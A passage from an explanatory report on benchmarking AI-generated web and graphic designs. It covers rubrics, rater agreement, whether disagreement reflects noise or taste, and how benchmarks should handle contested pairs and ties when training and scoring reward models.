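Two raters who give the same answers will agree on the winner under either set of weights, even though the two sets produce different winners. Their agreement therefore can't show which weights are right. If the raters disagree about whether missing content is worse than a broken form, the fixed weights remove that disagreement from the data without resolving it.

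A benchmark could instead use the weights that best predict which page raters choose in holistic votes. Those votes would then be the real standard, and the rubric would explain them. The weights would also describe an average of the raters, who may have quite different priorities.

A rubric gives no weight to qualities it leaves out. One judge in the portfolio trial complained about "tick box" marking, in which an excellent piece of designing and making can lose marks because it doesn't meet the exam board's criteria. Another said that a successful design can be better than any of its parts. Adding criteria reduces the first problem but not the second, because separate scores for type, color and layout don't measure how well they work together.

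Adding criteria doesn't always add information either. Yang and colleagues cite research on halo effects, in which a rater's overall impression influences the score for each criterion. This may be one reason usability and visual appeal were so closely correlated in the Human Creativity Benchmark. If all eight scores on a rubric mostly reflect the same impression, their total adds little to a single overall score and takes longer to collect.

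Writing good rubrics also takes a lot of time. Li and colleagues estimated that writing one tree by hand takes 20 minutes, not counting research, or 218 hours for the benchmark's 654 pairs. They used Gemini to write the trees for the full benchmark, but found that its criteria for general requests were sometimes too specific or too broad. One tree required a row of stars for rating a "Demonstration", but the page labeled the same feature "Presentation". The guidelines required annotators to accept equivalent features, so even a yes-or-no leaf can require judgment.

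### Agreement produced by instruction

Some developers treat low agreement as a fault in the rubric. *Build an expert judge*, a guide to building AI judges from Google's Chrome for Developers, recommends having experts write a rubric and use it to label 30 to 50 samples "pass" or "fail". If the experts' kappa is below 0.61, the guide recommends revising the rubric to cover the cases they disagreed on and repeating the process until kappa reaches 0.61.

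The final kappa is then biased upward, because the process stops only when the value is high enough. Suppose two designers have a true kappa of 0.5 and each pass half the samples. With 30 samples, they would reach 0.61 by chance about 20% of the time. With three fresh sets of samples, they would reach it at least once about half the time, even if the revisions had no effect. A developer can avoid this by finalizing the rubric before measuring agreement on new samples with new designers.

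Revisions can also raise agreement by choosing one side of a real dispute. In the guide's example, one designer takes "playful" to mean creative language and another takes it to mean bright colors. A company can legitimately choose one meaning for its own brand, and its designers should then apply it. A benchmark of general design quality has no client to make that choice, so its author's preference becomes part of the ground truth. Chrome for Developers also warns that a kappa above 0.81 may mean the task is too easy or the experts are oversimplifying.

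### Which parts of a design suit a rubric

A criterion suits a rubric if raters can point to what would make the answer "yes" and the answer matters regardless of their taste. In *TASTE*, designers agreed about twice as much on whether the requested text was present and correct as on color harmony. Zhu and colleagues advise developers building models for single criteria to start with fidelity to the request and to treat aesthetic criteria as "soft preferences".

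Raters can check some aspects of appearance as well as function. For a different part of *AUV-Bench*, Deng and colleagues needed visual faults that they could insert into a page and a viewer could notice and locate, so they wrote 13 rules covering typography, layout, spacing, style consistency and color. The rules include color even though designers agreed least about it when they scored whole pages. A rater can check whether pale text is unreadable against its background, but whether the palette suits a bakery is a matter of taste.

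| Part of the design | Question for the bakery page | Suitable judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Requested content | Are the opening hours on the page? | Yes or no |
| Function | Can a visitor submit an order? | Yes or no, after trying it |
| Visible faults | Does any text overlap a photograph and become unreadable? | Yes or no |
| Spacing and hierarchy | Which page makes the main products easier to find? | Pairwise comparison |
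| Color, mood and imagery | Which page suits the bakery better? | Pairwise comparison |
| The design as a whole | Which page would you deliver to the bakery? | Holistic pairwise comparison |

Yes-or-no questions work better when they state the threshold. "Is the order button visible without scrolling at 1,280 by 800 pixels?" leaves less room for personal standards than "Is the order button prominent?", though someone still has to justify the threshold.

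Raters can judge the same pair both holistically and with a checklist, preferably holistically first so that the checklist doesn't influence what they value. If page A wins on looks but its order form fails, the benchmark can record both results. Combining them into one score would require deciding how many votes for the better-looking page a broken order form should cancel.

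## Is the disagreement noise or a difference in taste?

When 20 designers vote 12–8 between two bakery pages, each might pick the winner about 60% of the time if asked repeatedly, or twelve might firmly prefer it and eight firmly prefer the other page. In the first case, a separate label for each designer would record little more than chance. In the second, the eight minority votes accurately reflect what those designers prefer, and collecting more votes won't change that.

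Most panels probably combine the two. Several kinds of evidence can help to separate them:

| Evidence | If designers are inconsistent | If designers differ in taste |
|---|---|---|
| The same designer judges a pair again | The answer often changes | The answer stays the same |
| Two designers agree on many pairs | They are no more likely than others to agree on new pairs | They are more likely than others to agree on new pairs |
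| Designers explain their choices | Their reasons change from pair to pair | Each designer keeps returning to the same reasons |
| A model learns one designer's choices | It predicts that designer no better than a model of the whole panel | It predicts that designer better, given enough data |

### Asking the same person twice

The most direct test is to show designers the same pair again, some time later and without their first answers. Let W be the share of choices that designers repeat, and B the share of cases in which two designers agree. Two designers disagree in 1 − B of cases. A designer disagrees with their own earlier answer in 1 − W of cases, which differences between people can't explain. The share of disagreement that comes from lasting differences is therefore

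(W − B) / (1 − B)

In *DesignPref*, B is 0.624. If its designers repeated 70% of their choices, lasting differences would account for about 20% of the disagreement. If they repeated 90%, the figure would be 73%. No published study appears to report W for AI-generated pages. To measure it, 20 designers could each judge 60 pairs a second time, which would take each of them under half an hour at the 15 to 24 seconds per comparison reported by Peng and colleagues (2026). This would estimate W to within about three percentage points if the repeats were independent.

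In the nearest substitute, from the same paper, 13 of the 20 participants returned to the 106 pairs that had split the panel 10–10 or 11–9, and kept 92.7% of their choices. But they saw their earlier answer and had to write a reason for it, which probably encouraged them to defend it. Peng and colleagues also report that some participants switched sides when they met repeated or similar comparisons, and suggest that a person may attend to layout at one moment and color at the next. Such shifts make a label as hard to reproduce as carelessness would.

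Older studies asked people to rate ordinary web pages twice. In *Using Ratings and Response Latencies to Evaluate the Consistency*, Tractinsky, Cokhavi and Kirschenbaum (2004) had 40 students rate 50 pages after half a second and again after ten seconds. The pages' average ratings in the two rounds correlated at 0.92, but averages can be stable even when individuals' ratings are not. *Beautiful secrets* (Tractinsky and Klimov, 2022) gives the individual figures for an experiment with the same viewing times and number of images. The median correlation between a person's two sets of ratings was 0.60. Individual correlations ranged from −0.09, which means that person's second ratings were unrelated to the first, to 0.90, which suggests a clear and stable taste.

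For art and faces, researchers have measured both how consistently people repeat their own ratings and how much they agree with each other. Tractinsky and Klimov cite an experiment by Edward Vessel and Nava Rubin with abstract and real-world images. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* covers abstract artworks and faces. The last two columns of the table convert the correlations into the chance that two sets of ratings put a random pair of items in the same order.

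| Items | Correlation, same person twice | Correlation, two people | Same person orders a pair alike | Two people order a pair alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.60 | – | 70% | – |
| Abstract images | 0.67 | 0.20 | 73% | 56% |
| Real-world images | 0.71 | 0.46 | 75% | 65% |
| Abstract artworks | 0.71 | 0.19–0.21 | 75% | 56% |
| Faces | 0.80 | 0.48–0.58 | 80% | 66–70% |

When people rate the same abstract art more than once, they agree with themselves much more than with each other, so much of their disagreement reflects differences in taste. *Self-Relevance Predicts the Aesthetic Appeal of Real and Synthetic Artworks* also supports this conclusion. In one of its experiments, 75% of the variation in ratings was repeatable, and shared taste explained only 19% of the repeatable variation.

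The web page figure is harder to interpret. Some people may have changed their ratings because they noticed things in ten seconds that they had missed in half a second, which would make them look less consistent than they were. But the 2004 study deliberately mixed attractive and unattractive pages, and people can repeat a judgment more easily when the differences are large. They would probably reverse their judgments more often with two competent pages made for the same request. Tractinsky and Klimov mention a study that found rather low stability at all ages, and note that its images were few and very similar.

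Reinecke and Gajos provide far more data, from repeat ratings made minutes apart. These ratings imply an error variance of about 0.25, but that figure excludes the 4.9% of rating pairs that were more than two points apart. Each of those pairs differed by at least three points, so including them raises the error variance to at least 0.45, or about 16% of the spread among viewers of a single site, up from 9%. Most of the spread would still come from lasting differences between people, including how generously they rate, unless the short interval let many of them remember their first answers.

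### The reasons designers give

The 13 participants wrote 1,378 explanations, one each for all 106 contested pairs. Peng and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the explanations on the two sides of each pair and group the trade-offs. Four themes came up repeatedly:

- **Density:** some designers wanted a short list of options, while others wanted more plans or support channels in one view.
- **Light or dark themes:** some found light, neutral screens legible and trustworthy, while others found dark or saturated ones more premium.
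- **Imagery:** some valued large photographs and illustrations for their warmth, while others preferred plain layouts that kept attention on the task.
- **Prominence of actions:** some wanted a single high-contrast button, while others wanted more modes and filters in view and thought very sparse screens lacked power.

Both sides could apparently defend their choices, but this is weak evidence that they had firm preferences beforehand. People can find reasons for a choice they made almost at random, and GPT-5 had instructions to describe the main trade-off in every pair, so it would have described one even if the designers had chosen at random.

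A more informative test is whether a person gives the same reasons for different screens. In 2026, Peng and colleagues scored each participant's comments on four scales, such as readability against visual polish. They split the requests into random halves 500 times and compared each person's scores in the two halves. The median correlation was 0.92 for readability against polish and 0.84 for simplicity against completeness. It was 0.68 for imagery and 0.53 for color theme, where typically only 11 and 7 participants, respectively, had made enough comments to be included.

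The two highest correlations may partly reflect writing habits. Those scores depend on which idea a comment emphasizes, so someone who always writes "clean" would have a stable score even if they voted at random. The scores for imagery and color theme depend more directly on what a person liked or disliked in the chosen and rejected screens. They were less stable, but they were also based on fewer comments. Peng and colleagues developed their list of terms using all the comments, so comparing the two halves was not a completely independent test.

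Of the roughly 2,900 "much better" votes, 22.3% went against the majority. This favors a difference in taste over noise, because judges who were nearly indifferent would rarely vote "much better". But one designer cast 562 of the 2,900, which makes the evidence weaker.

### Models fitted to one designer

If designers have lasting differences in taste, a model trained on one designer's choices should predict that designer better than a model trained on everyone's. Peng and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training versions of UIClip, the model that scores screenshots. They used 360 of each designer's comparisons for training and 120 for testing, with no screen in both sets.

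| Votes used for training | Match with each designer's choices |
|---|---|
| None of these votes | 55.1% |
| 360 votes drawn from all designers | 56.7% |
| All 7,200 training votes | 57.5% |
| One designer's 360 votes, winner only | 57.2% |
| One designer's 360 votes, with strength | 60.2% |

The personal model outperformed the pooled model by 2.7 percentage points with a twentieth of the data. Peng and colleagues conclude that majority labels often fail to reflect individual preferences, which is true of any panel that disagrees. But the result doesn't show that a consensus is useless for predicting individuals, because the pooled model was far from predicting the consensus accurately.

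A predictor that always picked the majority's choice would match individual designers as often as they vote with the majority. With 62.4% agreement between designers, it would match them 75% of the time if the majority were the same size on every pair, and 62.4% of the time if about a quarter of pairs were unanimous and the rest split evenly. Any other mix of pairs would give a rate between these two.

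Figures from the 2026 paper narrow the range. The majority's choice matched 66.9% of the "better" votes and 77.7% of the "much better" votes, or about 69.5% of all votes. A model that always predicted the panel's majority choice would therefore beat the pooled model by about 12 percentage points and the personal models by about nine. The main limit on both kinds of model was their poor accuracy on new screens.

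Differences in taste may also not explain all of the 2.7-point gain. Without the strength of each vote, the personal models scored 57.2%, no better than the pooled model. The pooled model did use strength, but it learned from designers who meant very different things by "much better", while each personal model learned from one designer with one threshold. A pooled model trained only on winners would have separated differences in taste from differences in how designers used "much better", but the published comparison doesn't include one.

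### A new user as a mixture of earlier ones

New users won't judge 360 pairs before using an app, so Peng and colleagues (2026) ask each of them for only eight choices. They use those choices to find which earlier users the new user resembles.

All earlier users start with equal weight. After each choice by the newcomer, the method multiplies each earlier user's weight by the probability that the user would have chosen the same way, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose there are two earlier users and the newcomer picks a dark screen over a light one. If the first user would pick the dark screen with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3, their weights change from 50% each to 73% and 27%. The method chooses each question to reveal as much as possible about these weights. To predict a choice between two new screens, it finds the 100 most similar pairs in the old data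 and combines the earlier users' votes on them, giving more influence to users with higher weights.

Peng and colleagues tested the method by treating each of the 20 participants in turn as the newcomer. After eight choices, it correctly predicted 62.05% of the newcomer's other choices, compared with 59.80% for the best rival method. With no choices from the newcomer, it weighted every earlier user equally and predicted 61.12%, so the eight choices added 0.93 points, or about 22 correct predictions in 2,400. The 61.12% reflects the group's shared preferences, and it is higher than the 60.2% of the personal models from 2025. The two tests may have used different screens, though, since the untrained UIClip scored 56.5% in one and 55.1% in the other.

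Most of what these models can predict is therefore shared among raters. Most of the disagreement could still reflect taste rather than noise, because eight answers may be too few to reveal a person's taste, and a newcomer's taste may not resemble any mixture of 19 others. Peng and colleagues now describe shared data as the starting point and personal choices as a refinement.

They also ran an online study in which 12 new users compared screens made for them in four ways. Screens selected by the mixture method won 60.35% of comparisons. When an AI judge chose from the same 16 candidates using the user's written description of their taste, its selections won 50.9%. This is a good result for the whole system, but it isn't clear evidence that personalization helped, because none of the four conditions used the mixture method with equal weights. Much of the advantage could come from predicting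 what people generally like.

### What majority cycles can detect

Zhu and colleagues argue instead that the designers in *TASTE* share a weak common order, with noise from each rater, and that the data rule out groups with opposing tastes. Their main evidence is the small number of majority cycles.

A cycle occurs when a majority prefers image A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Five designers can produce one even if each of them is perfectly consistent:

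| Designers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |
| One | C | A | B |

Here A beats B by 3–2, B beats C by 4–1, and C beats A by 3–2, so the majority preferences form a cycle. If five designers ranked four images at random, about 21.1% of requests would contain a cycle. Cycles should be less common if the designers share an order, because the majorities will mostly follow it. Zhu and colleagues expected opposing groups of designers to produce more cycles. The observed rates ranged from 6% for correct text to 15% for overall preference, and the rates for four of the nine criteria were significantly below the random rate.

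The low cycle rates show that the rankings were related to one another, but they don't rule out opposing groups. Suppose three designers rank the images A, B, C, D and the other two rank them D, C, B, A. The larger group wins every comparison 3–2, so the majority order is that group's order and no cycle can appear. The *TASTE* votes rule out a split this uniform, since 36% of them were 4–1, which requires someone to break with their group. But opposing groups whose members sometimes disagree with each other would fit both the votes and the low cycle rates.

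The test also misses the sort of difference that designers described in *DesignPref*. In 1948, the economist Duncan Black showed that an odd number of voters cannot produce a majority cycle if the options lie along a single line and each voter likes an option less the farther it is from their favorite point. If four screens range from light to dark, designers can have different favorite shades without creating a cycle.

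The test has the same problem with food. Zhu and colleagues found cycles in only 10.7% of comparable samples of sushi rankings and 14.6% of samples of film ratings, both well below the random rate. Someone who ranks tuna last probably just dislikes tuna, but the test's reasoning would treat that ranking as noise around a weak order that everyone shares. Such differences may reflect stable personal taste, and we can't tell taste from noise when each person ranks the items only once. Even a rate of 21.1% wouldn't show which it was, because five designers with firm but unrelated tastes produce the same rate as five who rank at random.

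Contradictions within one designer's answers would be better evidence of noise. A designer who tossed a coin for all six comparisons of four images would contradict themselves in 62.5% of cases. Zhu and colleagues found no such contradictions in the released data, which cover 3,600 rankings, although random slips on even 2% of comparisons should have produced about 200. The procedure may have removed them, because designers continued choosing until their ranking was settled.

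### The case for keeping divergence

The Human Creativity Benchmark makes the strongest argument against treating disagreement as noise. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish convergence, where professionals apply shared standards that others can check, from divergence, where several judgments can be valid at once. They want models to be reliably correct where professionals converge and "steerable" where they diverge, meaning that users can direct the model toward their own taste. A single quality score doesn't show whether a model needs to be more reliable or more steerable. Hopkins and colleagues also worry that models trained toward an average will produce increasingly similar work.

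Their evaluators' comments give the idea some support. One found an advertising image "editorial and stylish", like luxury fashion photography, while another thought the same image looked heavy and cheap. An evaluator of desktop apps described judging by "personal opinion and taste". Differences like these probably don't come from inattention.

The benchmark's weak point is how it identifies divergence. Hopkins and colleagues measure convergence by agreement between evaluators, with the written comments as a further check, and they report no repeat judgments. But low agreement can also come from inattention or from different thresholds, as with the hallucination marks in *TASTE*. If agreement were the only test, the presence of an unrequested object would count as a matter of taste.

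Even so, it is useful to keep the individual votes before anyone knows how much of the disagreement is taste. Researchers can still calculate a majority from them, and can also see who disagreed and test whether the same people disagree again, which is impossible if a benchmark stores only the majority. The result of that test matters for steerable models, because a dark-theme setting is useful to a designer who keeps choosing dark pages but does little for one who chose a dark page once and would choose the light one tomorrow.

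## Should contested pairs be settled by majority, called ties or dropped?

Even a benchmark that keeps every vote usually scores models against one label per pair. When raters split almost evenly, the benchmark's creators can use the majority's choice, record a tie or leave the pair out. The same model can get quite different scores depending on which method they use.

### How often a majority is wrong

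A panel of five can easily pick the less popular page, as in the bakery example. Adding raters makes this less likely, but only slowly when opinion is almost evenly split. The table shows how often panels of different sizes pick page A when most raters prefer it.

| Share of all raters who prefer A | 3 raters | 5 raters | 21 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 68% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 83% |
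| 75% | 84% | 90% | 99% |

A panel needs about 65 raters for its majority vote to be right 95% of the time when opinion is split 60–40, and about 270 when opinion is split 55–45.

The number of wrong labels in a real dataset depends on how evenly its pairs divide people. For *TASTE*, where five designers voted on each pair, a simple model reproduces the shares of 3–2, 4–1 and 5–0 votes to within half a percentage point. It gives each pair its own split among all designers and assumes that these splits follow a symmetric beta distribution, a dome-shaped curve centered on 50–50. Under this model, the panel's choice matches that of most designers as follows:

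| Vote | Panel's choice matches that of most designers |
|---|---|
| 3–2 | 63% |
| 4–1 | 83% |
| 5–0 | 95% |
| All pairs | 76% |

About a quarter of the majority labels would therefore be wrong, assuming the five designers are a random sample of the designers the benchmark is meant to represent.

Wrong labels distort individual scores more than they distort a ranking. If 76% of labels are right and the errors are unrelated to the models' mistakes, a model that is truly 80% accurate scores about 66%, and one that is 70% accurate scores about 60%. The better model still leads, but by about 5 points instead of 10, so detecting the difference takes nearly four times as many pairs.

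### Weighting raters by their record

Majority vote gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard alternative in 1979, for cases in which several doctors record different answers about the same patient. Their method assumes that every case has one true answer, which nobody knows, and that each rater has their own error rates. It estimates both by repeating two steps:

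1. Compare each rater's answers with the current labels (majority labels at first) to estimate how accurate the rater is.
2. Use these accuracies to recalculate the probability of each answer on every pair, then return to the first step until the numbers stop changing.

For a two-way choice, if a rater is equally accurate whichever answer is true, a vote from a rater with accuracy r has a weight of

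log [r / (1 − r)]

A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so one rater of the first kind outvotes five of the second. Someone who clicks at random has a weight of about zero. The method needs raters who judge many of the same pairs, so it can't be used for an arena with one vote per pair.

The method also goes wrong when there is no single true answer. Suppose three designers firmly prefer light themes, two firmly prefer dark ones, and all five agree about everything else. If 40% of the pairs compare a light page with a dark one, the two who prefer dark themes match the majority on 60% of pairs, so the method estimates their accuracy at about 60%. Suppose it estimates the other three at 95%, allowing for a few slips. On the next light-dark pair, the votes for the light page have a combined weight of 8.8 and the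 votes for the dark page 0.8. The method gives the light page a probability above 99.9%, although the panel is split 60–40. More pairs of the same kind would push that probability even higher.

Zhu and colleagues identified the designer in each *TASTE* panel who agreed least with the others. Dawid–Skene would probably give that designer little weight. Unless repeat judgments show that the designer is inconsistent, it seems safer to treat a low weight as a reason to check the rater than to reduce their influence on the labels.

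### What raters mean by a tie

A tie can mean three different things: the two pages are equally good, both are bad, or the rater cannot judge. Li and colleagues object that arena votes for "both bad" can hide cases where one flawed page is clearly better than the other. A rater who cannot judge, perhaps because one page failed to load, has not compared the pages at all.

If ten designers firmly prefer page A and ten firmly prefer page B, a "tie" label records a judgment that none of them made. This does little harm if the label is used only to rank the models that wrote the pages, since each model gets equal credit. But a reward model trained on the label would learn to ignore a difference that matters to all 20 designers.

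Design datasets handle undecided raters in different ways:

| Dataset | Answers available to raters | What happens to an undecided vote |
|---|---|---|
| *DesignPref* | Four answers, each naming a winner | Raters must choose |
| *WebDevJudge* | A, B or tie | "Tie" becomes a label |
| *UIClip* | A, B or about the same | The pair gets no quality label |
| *FigmaEval* | A, B, tie or unable to judge | A tie is half a win for each side; "unable to judge" doesn't count |

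A forced choice captures slight preferences but makes them indistinguishable from guesses by judges who saw no difference. Those guesses should split about evenly across a large panel, so a panel of 20 can reveal a near tie that a panel of three would probably miss.

In *WebDevJudge*, 109 of the 654 labels (16.7%) are ties. Li and colleagues object to "both bad", but they tell AI judges to answer "tie" when two pages are equally good and also when both are unsatisfactory. A tie in this dataset therefore doesn't show that either page is acceptable.

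For *UIClip*, Wu and colleagues gave each screen a text description, adding "well-designed" for the winner of a pair and "poor design" for the loser. If a designer rated two screens about the same, the researchers left out those words but kept the rest of the description, so the model could still learn what the screens showed without learning a difference in quality that the designer didn't see.

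Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *FigmaEval*, asked professional designers to compare multi-screen app designs that AI agents had made in Figma, a design program. The researchers recorded "unable to judge" answers separately and excluded them from win rates. If a model wins 60 comparisons and loses 30, and designers cannot judge another ten, its win rate is 66.7%. Counting those ten as ties, each worth half a win, would lower it to 65%. Counting unjudged comparisons as ties pulls every model's win rate toward 50%, especially for models whose work is hard to open or inspect.

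AI judges raise a similar problem when they see a pair in both orders and change their answer. A common rule is to record a tie. Li and colleagues tried this with three judges that scored pages against a list of criteria, and agreement with the human labels fell by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points. The rule evidently removed more correct winners than it added correct ties. A changed answer is closer to a sign that the judge can't judge the pair than to a verdict that the two pages are equally good.

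### Two models of ties

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties, but two extensions from the 1960s and 1970s do. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives the formulas for both. In the Rao–Kupper model, for items of strength sᵢ and sⱼ,

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + κsⱼ)

P(tie) = (κ² − 1)sᵢsⱼ / [(sᵢ + κsⱼ)(κsᵢ + sⱼ)]

where κ is at least 1, and a larger κ means more ties. In the Davidson model,

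P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ + ν√(sᵢsⱼ))

P(tie) = ν√(sᵢsⱼ) / (sᵢ + sⱼ + ν√(sᵢsⱼ))

where ν (above zero) sets how common ties are. With κ = 1 or ν = 0, both reduce to Bradley–Terry.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes the different ideas behind the two models. Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge whose perception is not sharp enough will miss small differences, so in their model a page wins only if its perceived lead exceeds a threshold, log κ. Davidson wanted the odds of a page winning rather than losing to depend only on the two pages' strengths. If page A is three times as strong as page B, it should win three times as often as it loses, however many ties there are.

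In the table below, κ = 1.5 and ν = 0.5, so that both models predict ties on 20% of comparisons between equal pages.

| Strengths of A and B | Rao–Kupper: A wins, tie, B wins | Davidson: A wins, tie, B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 40%, 20%, 40% | 40%, 20%, 40% |
| 3 and 1 | 67%, 15%, 18% | 62%, 18%, 21% |
| 9 and 1 | 86%, 7%, 7% | 78%, 13%, 9% |

With these settings, the Davidson model predicts more ties between unequal pages, so benchmark designers with enough votes can check which model fits better by counting ties between strong and weak pages.

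The Davidson model also gives some support to the common practice of counting a tie as half a win. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), when comparisons are balanced, the model gives the same ranking as awarding two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. Arenas rarely have balanced comparisons, so they still need the full Davidson calculation to account for competitors that faced mostly weak rivals. Neither extension separates "equally good" from "both bad", because strengths only describe how pages compare with each other.

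### Scoring a model that never predicts a tie

Tie labels are a problem for reward models, which almost never give two pages exactly the same score. On *WebDevJudge*, a model that always names a winner can match at most 545 of the 654 labels, or 83.3%, because the other 109 are ties.

Researchers in machine translation faced the same problem when they compared automatic quality scores with human ones. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, found that human scores tied on 53% of pairs of English–German translations, mostly because neither translation had an error. A leading automatic scorer, Metric-X, tied on only 0.7%. They proposed an accuracy measure that gives credit for ties:

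accuracy = (winners predicted correctly + ties predicted correctly) / all pairs

In one example, people give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, which makes 15 pairs. One scorer gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and gets 14 pairs right. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and gets only nine right because it breaks all six ties. Yet the second scorer gets a perfect score on three older statistics that ignore human ties, while the first gets 0.78.

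To avoid penalizing scorers that never tie, Deutsch and colleagues count two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold. Their procedure, tie calibration, tries each score difference in the data as the threshold and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. Suppose a reward model's scores for five pairs of pages differ by 2.0, 1.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The higher score goes to the right page in the first two pairs and the wrong page in the third, and the last two pairs are labeled ties. A threshold of 0.4 raises the number of correct results from two to four, because the last two pairs now count as ties.

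Deutsch and colleagues choose the threshold using the same labels they use for scoring. This is reasonable for comparing scorers, since each gets its own best threshold, but the threshold may not work on other data. In Chinese–English data, the share of tied pairs rose from 23% in 2021 to 41% in 2022, and neither year's threshold suited the other year. A threshold also doesn't produce a consistent ranking, because page A can tie with B, and B with C, while A beats C.

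A scorer can also reach high accuracy mostly by predicting ties. A dummy scorer that called every English–German pair a tie scored 53.4%, compared with 60.5% for the best real one. Deutsch and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting how well a scorer does on ties and on pairs with a winner separately. This would be especially useful for design labels, since annotators working without a rubric disagreed mainly about when to call a tie, and a calibrated threshold partly reflects how readily they called ties.

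*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that score written answers, tests ties without a threshold. Each question in its "Ties" subset has several correct answers. A reward model earns credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and further credit if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. A design version could use three bakery pages that designers find equally good and one with unreadable text. Scores of 5.1, 4.9 and 4.6 for the good pages and 3.0 for the bad one would pass both tests. If the bad page scored 4.4, the order would still be right, but the model would fail the second test because the gap of 0.2 between the bad page and the lowest-scoring good page is smaller than the spread of 0.5 among the good pages.

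This test requires agreement about which pages are acceptable, so it suits visible faults better than matters of taste. Later researchers may also skip it. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excluded the Ties subset, which didn't fit the study's setup, and used 1,763 of the benchmark's 1,865 cases.

### What dropping pairs does to a score

Removing every 3–2 pair from *TASTE* would discard about 2,000 of its 4,320 pairs, and keeping only unanimous pairs would leave about 750.

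Filtering usually raises scores because the remaining pairs are easier. A randomly chosen designer from the five agrees with the majority on 74% of all pairs, and on 86% after the 3–2 pairs are removed. Filtering can also change which model ranks first. Zhu and colleagues trained four versions of a small scorer on *TASTE* and reported accuracy separately for each vote split. The middle column below combines their results for 4–1 and 5–0 votes, weighted by how common these votes are in the whole dataset.

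| Version of the scorer | All pairs | Without 3–2 pairs | Unanimous pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each image separately | 58.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Same, with the criterion in the prompt | 58.0% | 61.7% | 68.5% |
| Looks at both images together | 61.1% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Both changes | 58.6% | 57.7% | 62.9% |

When all pairs are counted, the version that processes both images together leads by at least 2.5 points, but its lead disappears when the 3–2 pairs are dropped. On unanimous pairs alone, it falls to third, and the version that was last overall comes first. Some of this reordering may be due to chance. If Zhu and colleagues tested on a fifth of the data, they had only about 150 unanimous pairs, which would give each score a margin of error of nearly eight points.

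Dropping contested pairs can also reverse a ranking of page-writing models. Suppose model X wins 60 pairs by 3–2 and model Y wins 40 pairs by 5–0. X wins 60% of the majority labels, but Y wins every pair remaining after the 3–2 pairs are dropped. Y also received 320 of the 500 votes, so in this case dropping contested pairs gives the ranking that better reflects how people voted.

Dropping pairs also changes what a benchmark covers. Designers in *DesignPref* agreed much more often about forms than about login screens. At those rates of agreement, if all pairs of the same type were equally divisive, panels of five would reach at least 4–1 on about 80% of the form pairs and 49% of the login pairs. Dropping 3–2 votes would therefore increase the share of forms in the benchmark and reduce the share of login screens.

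A unanimous vote doesn't prove that a pair is clear. When four of the five *TASTE* designers agreed on a pair, the fifth agreed with them only about 71% of the time. Some pairs therefore get a 5–0 vote by chance when the wider population is split 4–1 or 3–2. A benchmark that selects pairs for high agreement and then reports agreement from the same votes will overstate it. One remedy is to select pairs using one panel's votes and label them using a second panel's.

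### Experiments with filtered training data

Recent experiments have compared ways of filtering preference data for training, but they provide only indirect evidence about contested design pairs. They used written answers rather than designs, and automatic scores rather than divided human panels.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) tested removing pairs whose labels conflicted with the scores of an independently trained reward model. This improved results on almost all benchmarks for Llama and Qwen models trained with direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The finding may not apply to pairs that split human judges, because a 3–2 vote can accurately record divided opinion rather than a labeling error.

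*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested something closer to a filter for contested pairs, removing pairs whose two answers had similar scores. One filter used the difference in overall score, and the other used the largest difference on any single criterion. When they removed 20% or 40% of the pairs, the choice of filter made almost no difference. When either removed 90%, performance fell sharply on both benchmarks, which suggests that training needs some hard pairs. Keeping only the unanimous pairs in *TASTE* would remove 83%, close to the 90% that hurt performance.

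*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a method that reverses disputed labels instead of dropping them. Two reward models checked each label. People who then judged a sample of the results agreed with 86% of the labels the method kept and 92% of those it reversed. When a single older reward model did the checking, people agreed with only 57% of the reversed labels, so the method depends heavily on the quality of the checker.

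No comparably good checker appears to exist for graphic design. The best ready-made scorer that Zhu and colleagues tested matched only 54.3% of the majority labels. If 76% of those labels are right and the scorer's errors are unrelated to the panel's, only about 31% of the labels that differ from the scorer's would be wrong, so reversing them would introduce more errors than it fixed.

### Choosing a rule

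Majority vote is defensible when someone has to pick a winner, as when a bakery can publish only one page. It also works for ranking models over many pairs, provided the benchmark reports the vote counts and doesn't treat a 3–2 label as certain. Dawid–Skene weights are appropriate when the question has a right answer, such as whether the order form works, or when repeat judgments show a rater is inconsistent.

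A tie label is defensible when raters say two pages are equally good and the model's users could accept either. "Both bad" needs its own label, since a developer might discard both pages, and "unable to judge" should not count as a vote. If a panel splits evenly because its members firmly prefer opposite pages, a soft label is more accurate than a tie.

Dropping contested pairs makes sense when a benchmark tests only whether a model can recognize clear differences. Its creators should state that limit and report how many pairs they removed and what kinds. Moderate filtering also seems reasonable for training data, though nobody appears to have tested it on design pairs. A benchmark presented as a measure of design preferences in general should keep the contested pairs, because they are a large part of what designers are asked to judge.

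If the individual votes are available, calculating the score under two or three of these rules takes almost no extra work. If two reward models swap ranks depending on whether pairs decided by a 3–2 vote count, the benchmark should report both results and not declare a winner.

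## How can a reward model be trained and scored on the whole spread of judgments?

A majority label, a tie and a dropped pair all discard how the votes split. A soft label records the split as a share, so if designers vote 3–2 for the first bakery page, the label is 0.6. To use this label, a reward model has to predict the share of votes as well as the winner, and the benchmark needs a score that rewards accurate shares.

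### The loss on a 3–2 pair

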